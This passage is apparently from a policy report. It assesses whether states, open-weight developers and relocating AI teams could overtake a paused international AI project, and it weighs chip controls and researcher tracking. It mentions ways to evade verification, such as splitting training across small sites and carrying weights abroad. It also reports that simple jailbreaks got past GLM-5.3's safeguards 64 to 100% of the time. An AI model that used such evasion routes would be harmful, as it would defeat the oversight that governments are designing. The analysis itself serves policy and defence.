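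*Le Chonk on the Scales* (Maier, 2026) reports that Mistral trained Large 4 from scratch on 3,800 Grace Blackwell chips in its own European data centers. Those chips are equivalent to about 9,500 H100s, less than 1% of the capacity of Colossus 2. That is almost the same capacity as the outsider with 10,000 chips in the earlier calculations, and Mistral used it to build a model with a trillion weights. France also plans a gigawatt-scale site, but Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect it at best to match what the leaders built years earlier.

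South Korea makes much of the world's high-bandwidth memory, yet in June 2026 Phillips-Robins and colleagues knew of no major AI cluster operating there. That could change quickly, because Nvidia announced in October 2025 that it would supply more than 260,000 chips to the South Korean government and several large companies. If the chips were all as powerful as GB200s, together they would have more than half the computing power of Colossus 2, though no single developer would control them.

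Japan was once a leader in supercomputing, but *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) describes its role in AI as marginal. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, counted 79,000 H100-equivalents in the known clusters of all the G7 countries except the United States, so Japan's known clusters held fewer than that. (Such counts miss a lot. The same database listed about 1.1 million for the United States, while Stanford HAI (2026) put the world total at 17.1 million.)

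India's main problem is construction time. One company opened a 100-megawatt site in Mumbai six years after buying the land. In a financial model by Phillips-Robins and colleagues, India would rise from fifth to second among ten countries as a place to invest if projects there took a year less. By late 2025 India's government had arranged shared access to about 38,000 AI chips, but these were spread across many private providers and many users wanted them.

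### The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia

The Gulf states have the money and can build quickly, so the main question is who controls the chips. Liu and Turobov's *AI supply chain country report* (2026) distinguishes activities on a country's territory from those of companies based there, and warns that neither proves government control.

An Emirati government that wanted to race on its own would have to break with the supplier of its next chips. *U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez, 2025) describes a preliminary agreement to let the Emirates import up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. American companies would get 400,000 for their own data centers, and the Emirati company G42 would get 100,000. G42 owns Stargate UAE, a planned campus whose first phase is meant to hold about 100,000 chips, but OpenAI and other American firms are expected to run the AI systems there. The export licenses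 would probably bar Chinese technology and staff and allow American inspections.

Saudi Arabia's first order was much smaller, at 18,000 chips, or about 45,000 H100-equivalents. But the state-owned company HUMAIN expects to own and operate the whole cluster and train national models on it. The Saudi cluster may therefore matter more than the larger Emirati campus when assessing which states could race independently. As of October 2025, these were plans, and Washington had disclosed no license for the Saudi chips.

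War could delay both countries. Iran's military has publicly threatened Stargate UAE, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues calculate that a long conflict would drop the Emirates from first place to sixth in their ranking.

### Russia, Iran and North Korea

Sanctions make a frontier attempt nearly impossible for these three, because nobody can smuggle half a million chips a year to a small buyer unnoticed. A modest cluster is more feasible. Yandex's Chervonenkis, the largest Russian AI supercomputer of 2021, has 1,592 Nvidia A100 chips, equivalent to about 500 H100s. A cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents would be 20 times as large, but only 1.5% of what Epoch AI estimates smugglers brought into China.

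Those 10,000 would cost about $300 million at legal prices. Smugglers charge more, but the sum is within reach even for North Korea, whose hackers stole about $1.5 billion from a single cryptocurrency exchange in 2025, according to the FBI. They would need perhaps 8 to 15 megawatts, which any of the three could supply. (How well a state could hide such a site is a question for a later section.)

A shortage of experienced engineers is probably the tightest constraint. Russia has a substantial software industry and companies that train their own language models. Iran and North Korea would find it much harder to recruit people who have run a large training job, although published methods and AI coding assistants make that experience less necessary each year.

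The public record is a poor guide to what sanctioned states can do, because a government that obtained chips illegally would have good reason to keep its model out of rankings. It is safer to plan around the chips such a state could buy and power than around the models it has released.

### Three thresholds

Matching the frontier is the hardest of three thresholds a state might reach. The second is the level at which a joint project has paused. The third is the level at which a model would give serious help to someone planning a cyberattack or a biological weapon, and it may be well below the other two.

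The table below applies the waiting-time formula from the section on falling costs. It assumes that the project paused at a capability that takes 10^28 FLOP with today's methods and that a model dangerous if misused takes 10^26. The second number is a guess and is probably too high. Abecassis and colleagues note that the most advanced closed models had reportedly passed national-security risk thresholds by 2025. Anthropic, for example, added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would help with weapons of mass destruction. The first model known to have used more than 10^26 FLOP had come out only three months before Opus 4, and methods have improved since.

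Where the table gives two waits, the first assumes that requirements fall threefold a year and the second that they fall tenfold.

| Chips | H100-equivalents | Wait for the paused level | Wait for the misuse level |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small smuggled cluster | 1,000 | 6.1 or 2.9 years | 1.9 or 0.9 years |
| Mistral's training cluster | 9,500 | 4.0 or 1.9 years | None |
| Saudi Arabia's first order | 45,000 | 2.6 or 1.2 years | None |
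| Known G7 clusters outside the US | 79,000 | 2.1 or 1.0 years | None |

None of the four would match the frontier, but all would reach the paused level within about six years, and three could train a model at the assumed misuse level today. These estimates assume that the owner buys no more chips and uses all its chips for a single year-long training run. The waits would be longer if the owner also used the chips for other work or had an inexperienced team.

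More developers also reach any fixed level over time. Epoch AI extrapolates from current trends that about 30 notable models will have been trained with more than 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Better methods would let still more developers reach the same level.

Iran and North Korea can't compete at the frontier, but that gives little protection to a project worried about misuse. Its lead over them gives it time to prepare defenses, and a pause uses up some of that time. Race pressure from such states is weaker, because a project can see from their chip supply that they are years from overtaking it unless they steal its weights.

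### A bloc of mid-sized states

Abecassis and colleagues, a group of 29 that includes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, argue that mid-sized economies, which they call "bridge powers", could build competitive frontier models if they pooled their resources. They say a country that only buys foreign AI depends on a supplier who can cut it off, but would fall behind if it refused to buy.

For compute, the blueprint cites Germany's Jupiter supercomputer, with 24,000 chips, and five European "gigafactories" that were to have at least 100,000 chips each by 2027. For talent, it reports that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. That figure overstates the bloc's talent, because it includes people who left for California long ago, and citations measure influential papers better than experience with large training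 runs. The blueprint argues that good pay and a public mission could bring many of those who left back home.

The authors write that pooled computing would probably be enough to produce frontier models in the next few years, but that keeping up would probably take significantly more investment. They project that a leading cluster will cost $5.7 billion in 2026 and $20.6 billion in 2028, and repeat a warning that such projections are unreliable. They also concede that the plan relies on American chips.

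The warning was justified. Quartz (2026) reported that five data centers of a gigawatt or more were due to open in 2026, and an earlier Epoch AI estimate puts the hardware alone at about $30 billion per gigawatt, five times the blueprint's figure for the year. The gigafactories are late. Nobody had begun building one by June 2026, and most countries need two to three years to finish one, so the first would open in mid-2028 or later.

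The bloc is thus unlikely to match developers that keep racing, but it looks much stronger against a project that has paused. If the five gigafactories opened with 100,000 GB200s each, they would hold 1.25 million H100-equivalents, slightly more than Colossus 2 has now, and could perform 10^28 FLOP in under eight months. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes that in 2031 Europe will own about 5% of the world's AI compute, China 15%, and all other countries except the United States 11%. A bloc that somehow united Europe with all those other countries would have about as much as China.

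Such a bloc would be a second joint project, and the first would have to treat it as a competitor. Its proponents want it to reach the frontier and then "track or even surpass" it. They also want it to specialize in reliable AI and say that it need not dominate, so it might be more careful than most competitors. But they propose no limit on capability, and a bloc founded to escape dependence on American AI would have little reason to stop because an American-led project had stopped.

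Whether the rival bloc forms could depend on who joins an American-led project. If the allies on Forethought's list of founders joined, the bloc would lose most of its money and its hold on the chip supply chain, and France and India would have to look for other partners. If the United States went ahead without its allies, they would have their strongest reason yet to build their own, and several of them could already build on EFAI.

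## Assessing open-weight developers

A state with 1,000 H100-equivalents would need three to six years to train a model at the level where a joint project had paused. If a developer published the weights of such a model, the state could download them the same day. The strongest open-weight model in December 2026 is Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that it has 3 trillion weights, which take up 3 terabytes at one byte per weight. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so about 40 of them can hold the model. Those 40 chips and their share of a data center would cost about $1.2 million, and the state's 1,000 chips could run about 25 copies.

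The best open-weight model sets a minimum capability that anyone with modest hardware can have, and that minimum never falls. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, explains why. A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse, ban users, repair safeguards or withdraw the model. It permanently loses those options when it publishes the weights, because other people can share copies and run them privately. It can train the model to refuse harmful requests, but anyone who has the weights can often undo that training easily. A later agreement could stop the next release, but it couldn't remove the models already in circulation.

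The minimum is also rising quickly. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, GLM-5.2, which Z.AI published in June 2026, averaged 11 steps. Kimi K3, whose weights were due about six weeks later, averaged 17. UK AISI and CAISI report that Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts.

### How far open models trail

The most recent measurement, from December 3, 2026, is in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). It measures each major open-weight model's lag from the first day a publicly available closed model scored at least as high to the day the open model's weights became public. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out on November 4, matched a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. No open model had beaten Kimi K3.1 Pro by December 3, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days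 behind when it came out on December 1.

The lag at release has varied without a clear trend. It was 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3.

Epoch AI averages out these jumps. For every day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, it took the best open model and found the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months. This test is lenient, because an open model counts as caught up if it comes out ahead in as few as 5% of re-estimates from resampled data. When Epoch AI required the open model to score higher outright, the lag rose to six months.

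Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gets 4.4 months from METR's data on how long a task a model can complete half the time. A task's length is the time a person would need to do it. Mozilla campaigns for openness, but its figure agrees with Epoch AI's.

Government testers find somewhat longer lags. CAISI (2026) judged GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older. UK AISI put the lag of recent open models on hacking tasks at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a lag of six to seven months for the newer GLM-5.3 in October. A test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly, listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, gave a lag of about seven months.

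### Why scores may flatter open models

How far open-weight models lag depends heavily on whether their developers can see the test beforehand. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on the public ones and eight to ten on the private ones. Epoch AI says this is probably because open-weight developers tune their models harder for public tests. Consistent with this, DeepSeek V4 did much worse on CAISI's tests than on the tests DeepSeek chose.

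Neither Raschka nor Epoch AI can count the models that closed developers keep private.

Other errors make open models look further behind than they are. One data point in *How far behind are open models?* puts Kimi K2.5 ten months behind because it was the first open model to pass a score that a closed model had passed ten months earlier. Kimi K2.5 was closer to the frontier than that. UK AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of open models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. Thousands of users can make that effort after a release.

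The private tests are probably the better guide to how a model handles unfamiliar problems, but to be safe, a project planning a pause should still allow for the shorter lags.

### How long a paused project stays above the minimum

Suppose a joint project had stopped on December 3 at the level of Claude Fable 5.2, then the best public model. If open-weight developers took as long to reach that level as closed developers had, everyone would have a model at that level 93 days later, in early March 2027.

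Open-weight developers would need longer to catch up if they had been relying on diffusion, which runs out as they close the gap. The table applies the catch-up formula to four measured lags. The 55% diffusion share comes from the earlier calculation based on China's tenfold disadvantage in compute, and the 80% share corresponds to AI Futures Project's estimates.

| Measured lag | Wait with no diffusion | Wait with 55% | Wait with 80% |
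|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, 93 days | 3.1 months | 4.4 months | 6.2 months |
| Epoch AI, 4 months | 4.0 months | 5.8 months | 8.0 months |
| CAISI on GLM-5.2, 6 months | 6.0 months | 8.7 months | 12.1 months |
| Private benchmarks, about 9 months | 9.0 months | 13.1 months | 18.1 months |

If the project paused with an unreleased model three months ahead of the public ones, each lag in the first column would be three months longer.

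Mozilla's data suggest that the wait could also be shorter than the lag. The length of task that open models can handle has been doubling every 3.9 months, against 5.5 for closed models. At those rates, open models would cover the present gap in 3.1 months instead of 4.4 if closed models stood still. (They would also overtake closed models within 11 months if nobody stopped, which is a reason not to trust the trend very far.)

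Developers release open-weight models at intervals, so when one reaches the paused level depends partly on luck. Moonshot's last two releases were about 100 days apart, so if a developer's model fell just short of that level, its next might not come for another three months.

Once an open model reaches the level at which the project paused, the pause no longer keeps that capability from criminals or hostile states. Any secret program can also build on the open model without stealing anything. If the project had paused at a level where AI can do most AI research, anyone with enough chips could automate that research too. The project would still have more chips than most outsiders and could run more copies, but its models would no longer be better than theirs.

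Until then, defenders have time to prepare. The organizations that got early access to Mythos Preview in April 2026 used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. About five months later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) warned in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that Z.AI's open model GLM-5.3 now had similar abilities. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.AI, but Epoch AI also found the model dangerous. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes a controlled test in which GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each.

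A series of critical software flaws came to light in October, and the repairs were still unfinished after five months. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) wrote that patching the internet would take a long time and that emergency responders were under strain.

### Who publishes the strongest models and who pays

Most of the leading open-weight developers are Chinese, including Moonshot, Z.AI, DeepSeek and Xiaomi. American companies publish weights too. Tunguz (2026) mentions Amazon, as well as Thinking Machines, which released a model with 975 billion weights in July.

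These companies publish less than the word "open" suggests. Mozilla examined 16 notable releases and found that none included the information about training data that the standard definition of open source requires. Outsiders therefore get a working model but only part of the information needed to build the next one.

Moonshot has too few chips to serve everyone who wants its models, which gives it a practical reason to give its weights away. Krywko (2026) explains in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that other companies can host a published model on their own chips, so the model can spread much further than Moonshot's data centers would allow. A Chinese company that is short of chips gains more from this than an American one.

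Investors pay for much of the work. CAISI reports that Z.AI had revenue of $105 million in 2025, about 1% of what Anthropic spent on computing in one quarter of 2026. But Z.AI listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, and by July it was worth about $65 billion. Selling new shares worth 5% of the company would raise over $3 billion, about 30 times its 2025 revenue.

Investors will eventually want profits, which are harder to earn when a company gives its weights away. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* points out that Z.AI, DeepSeek and Moonshot don't sell anything, such as chips, that becomes more valuable when models are free. Amazon does, because customers who run open models often rent its servers. The article adds that some Chinese developers have already begun closing their models to make money, though it says the heads of the three companies sincerely believe in openness.

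Open-weight developers will face more pressure to stop releasing their weights as their models improve, because companies give up more when they publish a model that customers would pay for. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that nobody used DeepSeek-R1 for economically valuable work, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the programming and agent tasks that earn Anthropic its revenue.

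The Chinese government has its own reasons to favor openness. *Guided Intelligence*, by Colville, Yang and colleagues, shows that the government's 2017 AI plan listed China's international position first among the opportunities AI offered. In April 2025, Xi Jinping told officials to help developing countries with AI, and free models are a cheap way to do that. In the first half of 2025, developers on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, built 39% of their modified models on Alibaba's free Qwen models.

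### Whether the minimum would keep rising under a joint project

A joint project would bind its members' developers, but this would matter little unless China joined. Amazon's Ergo is about three months behind China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, so a ban on American open releases would not lower the minimum capability that open weights now give anyone outside the project. If China joined and held its companies to the agreement, the strongest open-weight developer left outside might be France's Mistral, which is behind the Chinese leaders.

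A pause that China did not join would still slow Chinese developers, because they could no longer distill newer American models and would have to use scarce chips to do more of their own research. Falling compute requirements would offset some of that extra demand for chips. But a pause would help Chinese developers commercially. If the project stopped releasing better models, a Chinese open model that caught up would be as good as any on the market, and cheaper.

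The minimum could rise a little even if nobody published another model trained from scratch. Kimi K3.1 Pro is Kimi K3 with additional training, which was enough to make it the best open model in the world. Anyone with Kimi K3's weights, enough chips and a good team could have attempted something similar.

Developers are less certain to publish their models' weights once they pass the paused project's level. A company that is behind gains users and prestige by publishing, and gives its rivals little. Once it passes the project, it would be giving away the best model in the world, and if the company is Chinese, Beijing would be letting the American government have that model too. A paused project should therefore expect open models to reach its level, but it can't assume that the first Chinese model to pass it will be open. If that model is closed, it will be harder to study, and the project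 will be less sure how far behind it is.

### What governments have done about open releases

In October 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, the draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, and it would simplify licensing for open-source exports. A new release would still need a license, which would give officials an opportunity to stop it.

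ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* explains that an interim rule already requires companies to register exports of the listed technologies in advance, until the final list takes effect. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out almost three weeks after the proposal, so the interim rule did not end open releases.

Beijing may go further. Reuters reported in July that regulators were considering limits on foreign access to China's most advanced models. Xi praised openness at a conference that month but also called for monitoring, early warning and measures against misuse. One ChinaTalk writer argues that openness brings the government diffuse benefits, while the harms fall on a security state that doesn't want its opponents to have hacking tools.

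In the same article, three of the writers put the chance that Beijing would allow the release of a Chinese equivalent of Mythos with little interference at 20%, 35% and 45%. A fourth thought the government would most likely keep it secret. GLM-5.3, which Anthropic considers comparable to Mythos in its hacking abilities, appeared a month later. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.AI itself chose to delay releasing the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards. The company then published them under a license that lets anyone use and modify the model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. OpenAI and Anthropic require organizations to register before they can use the models most capable of hacking.

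The two-week delay did little to make the published model safe. In Anthropic's simulated tests, attackers using simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100% of the time. Delays like this could be more useful to governments, because they allow time to test a model before its weights are released. Moonshot also announced Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro 11 or 12 days before their weights were due, and UK AISI and CAISI published their tests of Kimi K3 within that period. A government would have about that long to decide whether to block a dangerous release.

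Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban on open-weight models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. ChinaTalk describes American policy since Mythos as a de facto licensing regime for frontier models, which gives the White House some influence over what American companies release. The White House has no such influence over Moonshot, and a ban on using Chinese models in the United States wouldn't stop people in other countries from running them.

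### What closing the weights would cost

Open models have real benefits, and UK AISI lists several. Users can keep their data private, adapt a model to their own work and rely on it not to change or disappear. Some safety research also requires the weights, including UK AISI's own work on what happens inside models. Mozilla gives examples of people large companies would probably never have served, such as a broadcaster building speech models for the Māori language and East African farmers diagnosing cassava diseases with a model that runs on a phone.

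Most of these uses don't need a frontier model. A phone can't run one, and safety researchers can learn a lot from older models. For research that requires the newest models, the project could let outside researchers work with the weights inside its own data centers, though it would then decide who got access.

The argument about power is harder to answer because it applies to frontier models. A joint project that kept its models closed would decide who could use the most capable AI and on what terms. In Forethought's design, the United States could make most of these decisions alone. Open models give everyone else an alternative if the project raises its prices or cuts them off. Krywko reports that Dean Ball argues a world dominated by open models would be dystopian, but Ball works for OpenAI, which sells access to closed models.

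Open weights spread power less evenly than their supporters hope. Colville and colleagues tested models from ten companies, some of them built by modifying Chinese models, and found traces of Chinese government "information guidance" in all of them. Developers who adapted the Chinese models struggled to remove this guidance. Users with the weights can choose where a model runs, but the model keeps much of what its makers trained into it.

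A joint project could keep many of the benefits of open-weight models by letting its members publish models no more capable than the best open model already available. Amazon's Ergo would have qualified in December 2026. Its release gave users an American alternative to Chinese models without raising the level of capability that was already openly available.

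## Assessing companies and researchers that move out of reach

If the members of a joint project banned frontier training outside the project, a developer could try to move to a country that had not joined and continue there. How serious a competitor it became would depend mostly on how much computing power it could get there.

### What can leave and what stays behind

Founders and researchers can leave within days and take most of what they know with them. Investors can fund them after they move, and a company can register a new parent company abroad. Even the weights of a model as large as Kimi K3.1 Pro fit on a pocket-sized drive. A limit on network traffic wouldn't stop someone from carrying a drive out, so the project would also have to control who can copy the weights.

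A company that moves abroad can't take its data centers with it. New ones take years to build, and the government it leaves can block the export of chips from the old ones. New chips come from a few suppliers, most of them in countries that Forethought wants as founders of the joint project. The company would therefore arrive with knowledge, money and perhaps stolen model weights, but would still have to find chips.

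### How Beijing undid the sale of Manus

The Chinese company Butterfly Effect launched Manus, an AI agent that does tasks such as coding and market research, in March 2025. That summer the company moved to Singapore and laid off staff in China, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). Crellin (2026) explains in *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus* that the move got around American limits on investing in Chinese AI companies and Chinese limits on sending intellectual property and capital abroad. Gordon (2026) points out in *China’s decision to block the $2 billion Meta-Manus deal* that the move may also have made advanced Nvidia chips easier to get.

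In December 2025, Meta bought Manus for about $2 billion. It promised that no Chinese owners would remain and that Manus would stop operating in China. Beijing announced an investigation in January. In March, Chinese authorities summoned Manus's chief executive, Xiao Hong, and chief scientist, Ji Yichao, to Beijing and barred them from leaving the country (RTP, *Pequim vai levantar proibição de viagem a fundadores de empresa de IA*, 2026). Both had been based in Singapore and had moved much of their personal wealth there, according to The Online Citizen's *China blocks Meta’s US$2B Manus acquisition amid intensifying AI rivalry* (2026).

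On April 27, China's top planning agency ordered the parties to undo Meta's purchase of Manus. *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (Chan, Leung and Chan, 2026) reports that the order was one line long and gave no reasons. By then, Manus employees had joined Meta's AI team and the sellers had received their money, so Gordon thought it unclear how anyone could reverse the sale.

Meta reversed the deal anyway. From the start of June, it shut Manus's staff out of its internal data systems and told its own employees to move their projects off Manus, according to Stan's *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (2026). Caixin's *Manus正式恢复独立运营 创始团队重新掌舵* (2026) reports that earlier investors, including Tencent, bought the company back for $2 billion and that the founders took charge again on September 1. AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit*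 (2026) reports that Manus then raised more than $500 million. Manus had also considered a joint venture incorporated in China, which would bring it back under Chinese company law.

Registration in Singapore gave Manus little protection, because Beijing could pressure the founders directly. Two of them went to Beijing when the authorities summoned them, and several of the company's main investors were Chinese. Founders who stayed abroad, with no family or investors in China, would have been much harder to pressure.

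Beijing undid the sale but not the move. Manus is still based in Singapore, and Xiao told staff in August of plans to return there. Beijing also could not take back whatever Meta had learned in the five months before Meta cut Manus off. Undoing the sale took eight months, which was fast enough for a company that, as Crellin notes, builds no models of its own and runs on Western ones. If a frontier laboratory had brought its weights and methods to a new owner, the owner would have had plenty of time to use them in eight months.

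Williams argues in *China’s theft of American AI tech is becoming more brazen* that the order ended "Singapore washing", in which Chinese companies move their headquarters to Singapore to seem less Chinese. Gordon expects some founders to respond by starting their companies abroad. If so, Beijing has encouraged founders to leave earlier by making it harder to move an established company.

### China's travel limits on AI researchers

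China has also tried to stop people from leaving. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* describes researchers handing their passports to their employers, a practice that began at DeepSeek. In May 2026, Bloomberg's *China said to expand travel curbs to top AI talent* reported that leading AI staff at private companies, including Alibaba, now needed official approval to travel abroad. Officials choose people for their importance to the country, whatever their rank or employer. These reports rely on anonymous sources, and nobody has published the number of people affected.

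The government has since put broader powers into law. Rules in force since September 15 let it bar people from leaving if they break technology export rules or endanger "industrial or technological security", according to AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). Two weeks later, InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also needed approval, even for short trips.

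The limits may keep some people from leaving China, but Bloomberg warns that they may also push ambitious engineers to go abroad earlier in their careers. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI experts in private firms now required to secure approval* adds that Chinese researchers already abroad may decide not to come home. A joint project would face the same problem because governments would probably negotiate it for months or years, giving anyone who expected a ban time to leave first.

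### How soon a relocated team would matter

An assessment can start with who has a reason to leave. Founders and investors would lose most from a ban, because their companies' value depends on selling frontier models. Most researchers could do similar work inside the project, unless it had no job for them or they objected to it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* estimates that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and that probably only hundreds of people are critical to frontier development. Losing 50 of these people could therefore be serious.

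Assessors next estimate how many chips the team could use in each possible host country. The waiting-time formula then gives a date. If the team's methods are a year ahead of the host's, the host waits exactly one year less, whatever the yearly rate of progress. The table assumes that the project paused at a level that takes 10^28 FLOP to reach with the host's present methods. The first wait in each pair assumes that the required compute falls threefold each year, and the second assumes that it falls tenfold.

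| Chips available | H100-equivalents | Wait without the team | Wait with the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| As many as $500 million would buy | 17,000 | 3.5 or 1.7 years | 2.5 or 0.7 years |
| Saudi Arabia's first order | 45,000 | 2.6 or 1.2 years | 1.6 or 0.2 years |
| One year of G42's planned imports | 250,000 | 1.0 or 0.5 years | Almost none |

The first row uses the sum Manus raised in October and the earlier estimate of about $30,000 per H100-equivalent, including the building. The last row assumes that all 100,000 of G42's chips would be GB200s. After the wait, the team would still need up to a year to train the model. Like Meta, the team might struggle despite having enough chips.

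Using the largest of these clusters instead of the smallest saves more time than having the team does. A project should therefore worry most about a team leaving for a country that already has a large cluster and is willing to give the team most of it. If the team also brought the project's weights, it could skip the training run and start using the model with a few dozen chips.

A company can also use foreign chips without moving, as Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly did in Southeast Asia. It could keep its staff in a member country and train its model in a non-member's data center, so the ban would have to cover what members' companies do abroad as well as what happens on members' territory.

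### Crypto exchanges and ships

Companies in other industries have often moved to escape regulation, with mixed results. The cryptocurrency exchange Binance left China in 2017, when the government banned such exchanges, and later claimed to have no headquarters. American prosecutors could still pursue it because it served American customers. In November 2023, Binance pleaded guilty to breaking American financial laws and agreed to pay more than $4.3 billion.

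Shipowners have been more successful. Many register their vessels in countries such as Panama and Liberia, where taxes are low and rules have often been lighter. Other governments responded by inspecting foreign ships that enter their ports, whatever flag the ships fly.

Both examples suggest that governments can regulate a company that has moved if it still needs something from them, such as customers or ports. An AI company needs chips, but chips keep working for years after delivery, while a ship has to keep returning to port. The supplier therefore has much less influence once the host country has enough chips. Enforcement could also come too late. Binance operated for six years before it pleaded guilty, and although a fine can still punish money laundering after that long, it would not stop someone from training a dangerous model in the meantime.

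### Controlling chips and bargaining with hosts

Chip controls are the most promising remedy, because a relocated team can't bring a data center with it. But they have to account for the ways companies move. The American remote-access rule, for example, applies to companies headquartered in China, and a company can change its headquarters. The project's rule should also depend on who owns the company, who works there and where they came from.

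Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) recommends that governments track chips from the factory onward. It warns that developers could split a large training run across sites with about 5,000 chips each, so inspectors may have to monitor fairly small data centers. That would burden many universities and businesses that have nothing to do with frontier AI. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests using financial intelligence to look for chip rentals and hiring, which could narrow the search but would give governments access to many private business records.

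The project could also make chip sales conditional on a host's promise not to allow frontier training. The host would have to accept inspections, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* raises the possibility of search warrants approved by an international judge appointed with the host's consent. A Gulf state that wants hundreds of thousands of American chips a year would lose more than it gained by sheltering one company. According to a Caixin headline, Singapore responded to the Manus affair by saying that nobody had broken its laws and that it respected other countries' security concerns. A government with that attitude might accept such conditions with little resistance.

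Host countries could ask for a share of the project's benefits or a vote in return for accepting the conditions, and some might prefer to join a rival bloc. The conditions would also have little effect on China, which makes its own chips and already faces American controls. If China stayed out of a Western project, it would be the most worrying destination for researchers, though many would have personal or political reasons not to go.

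### Keeping researchers in the project

The project could pay researchers to stay. Tom's Hardware reports that Meta has offered bonuses of $100 million to hire experts from competitors. Matching that for 300 critical researchers would cost $30 billion, almost as much as a one-gigawatt data center. A large American-led project might afford it, but EFAI's initial funding would cover only about a dozen people. Most researchers would probably stay for less, especially if the project had the best chips and the only legal frontier work in the member countries. Money is less likely to keep someone who thinks the project is wrong.

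Non-compete agreements, which forbid people to work for a competitor for a time after they leave, cost less but are weak. California, home to several of the leading AI companies, refuses to enforce nearly all of them, and a court in the host country might do the same. They would also work badly for a paused project, because its methods may still be the best in the world when a departing researcher's waiting period ends. The knowledge of a researcher who leaves while the project is racing goes out of date much sooner.

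A government can also let people leave but forbid them to do certain work abroad. Since October 2022, for example, American citizens and residents have needed a license to help some Chinese factories make advanced chips. A similar rule for frontier AI would deter people who hoped to return or had property at home, but it would have little effect on anyone else.

Exit bans are the most extreme measure and do the most harm to people who have done nothing wrong. The advocacy group Human Rights in China (HRIC, 2026) objects that one part of the new Chinese rules lets officials ban people from leaving for up to three years over their conduct abroad, without charges, a court hearing or a chance to defend themselves. People learn of the ban only after they come home. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects the right to leave any country, with exceptions for national security,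 but a democracy would have trouble justifying a ban based only on what a person knows.

### Tracking the people who matter most

Tracking researchers is less drastic than forbidding them to leave, and it looks practical because so few people are critical. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes that governments track the activities of a large share of top researchers, interview them about their work, and offer whistleblowers asylum and money. Scher and Thiergart also recommend interviews and whistleblower programs, which need no new technology and could begin within a year. Several people suddenly leaving the same team would be a useful warning even if nobody knew their plans.

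The civil-liberties objection is that governments would be watching people because of their profession, without suspecting them of anything. A government could also use such a list to silence its critics, since AI researchers are some of the people best able to say when a project is unsafe. Lists like this also tend to expand to cover more people. In China, the reported controls reached some executives' families within four months of the first reports about private companies.

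Longer lists also produce more false alarms. Suppose ten researchers joined forbidden projects in a year and monitors wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else. With 5,000 people on the list, the monitors would investigate about 50 innocent people. If they added everyone who attends the top AI conferences, about 70,000 people by the draft agreement's estimate, they would investigate about 700.

Some safeguards would make tracking easier to defend. The project could track only people who had worked with its most sensitive methods, tell them about the tracking when it hired them, and stop after a fixed period. An independent court could hear complaints. Interviews could take place on neutral ground with guarantees of safety, as Scher and Thiergart suggest, and could cover only forbidden work.

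A narrow list would still miss some of the people the project most needs to find. The draft agreement acknowledges that a few researchers with ordinary hardware might pursue a completely different approach to AI. Chip controls would do little to stop them, and if they had never worked for a leading company, nobody would know to list them.

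## Estimating how large a secret national program could be

A government can hide a much larger project than a few researchers can. It can buy through front companies, build on military land and order its staff to keep quiet. Several governments have done all of this while developing weapons they had promised not to build.

### Weapons programs inside treaties

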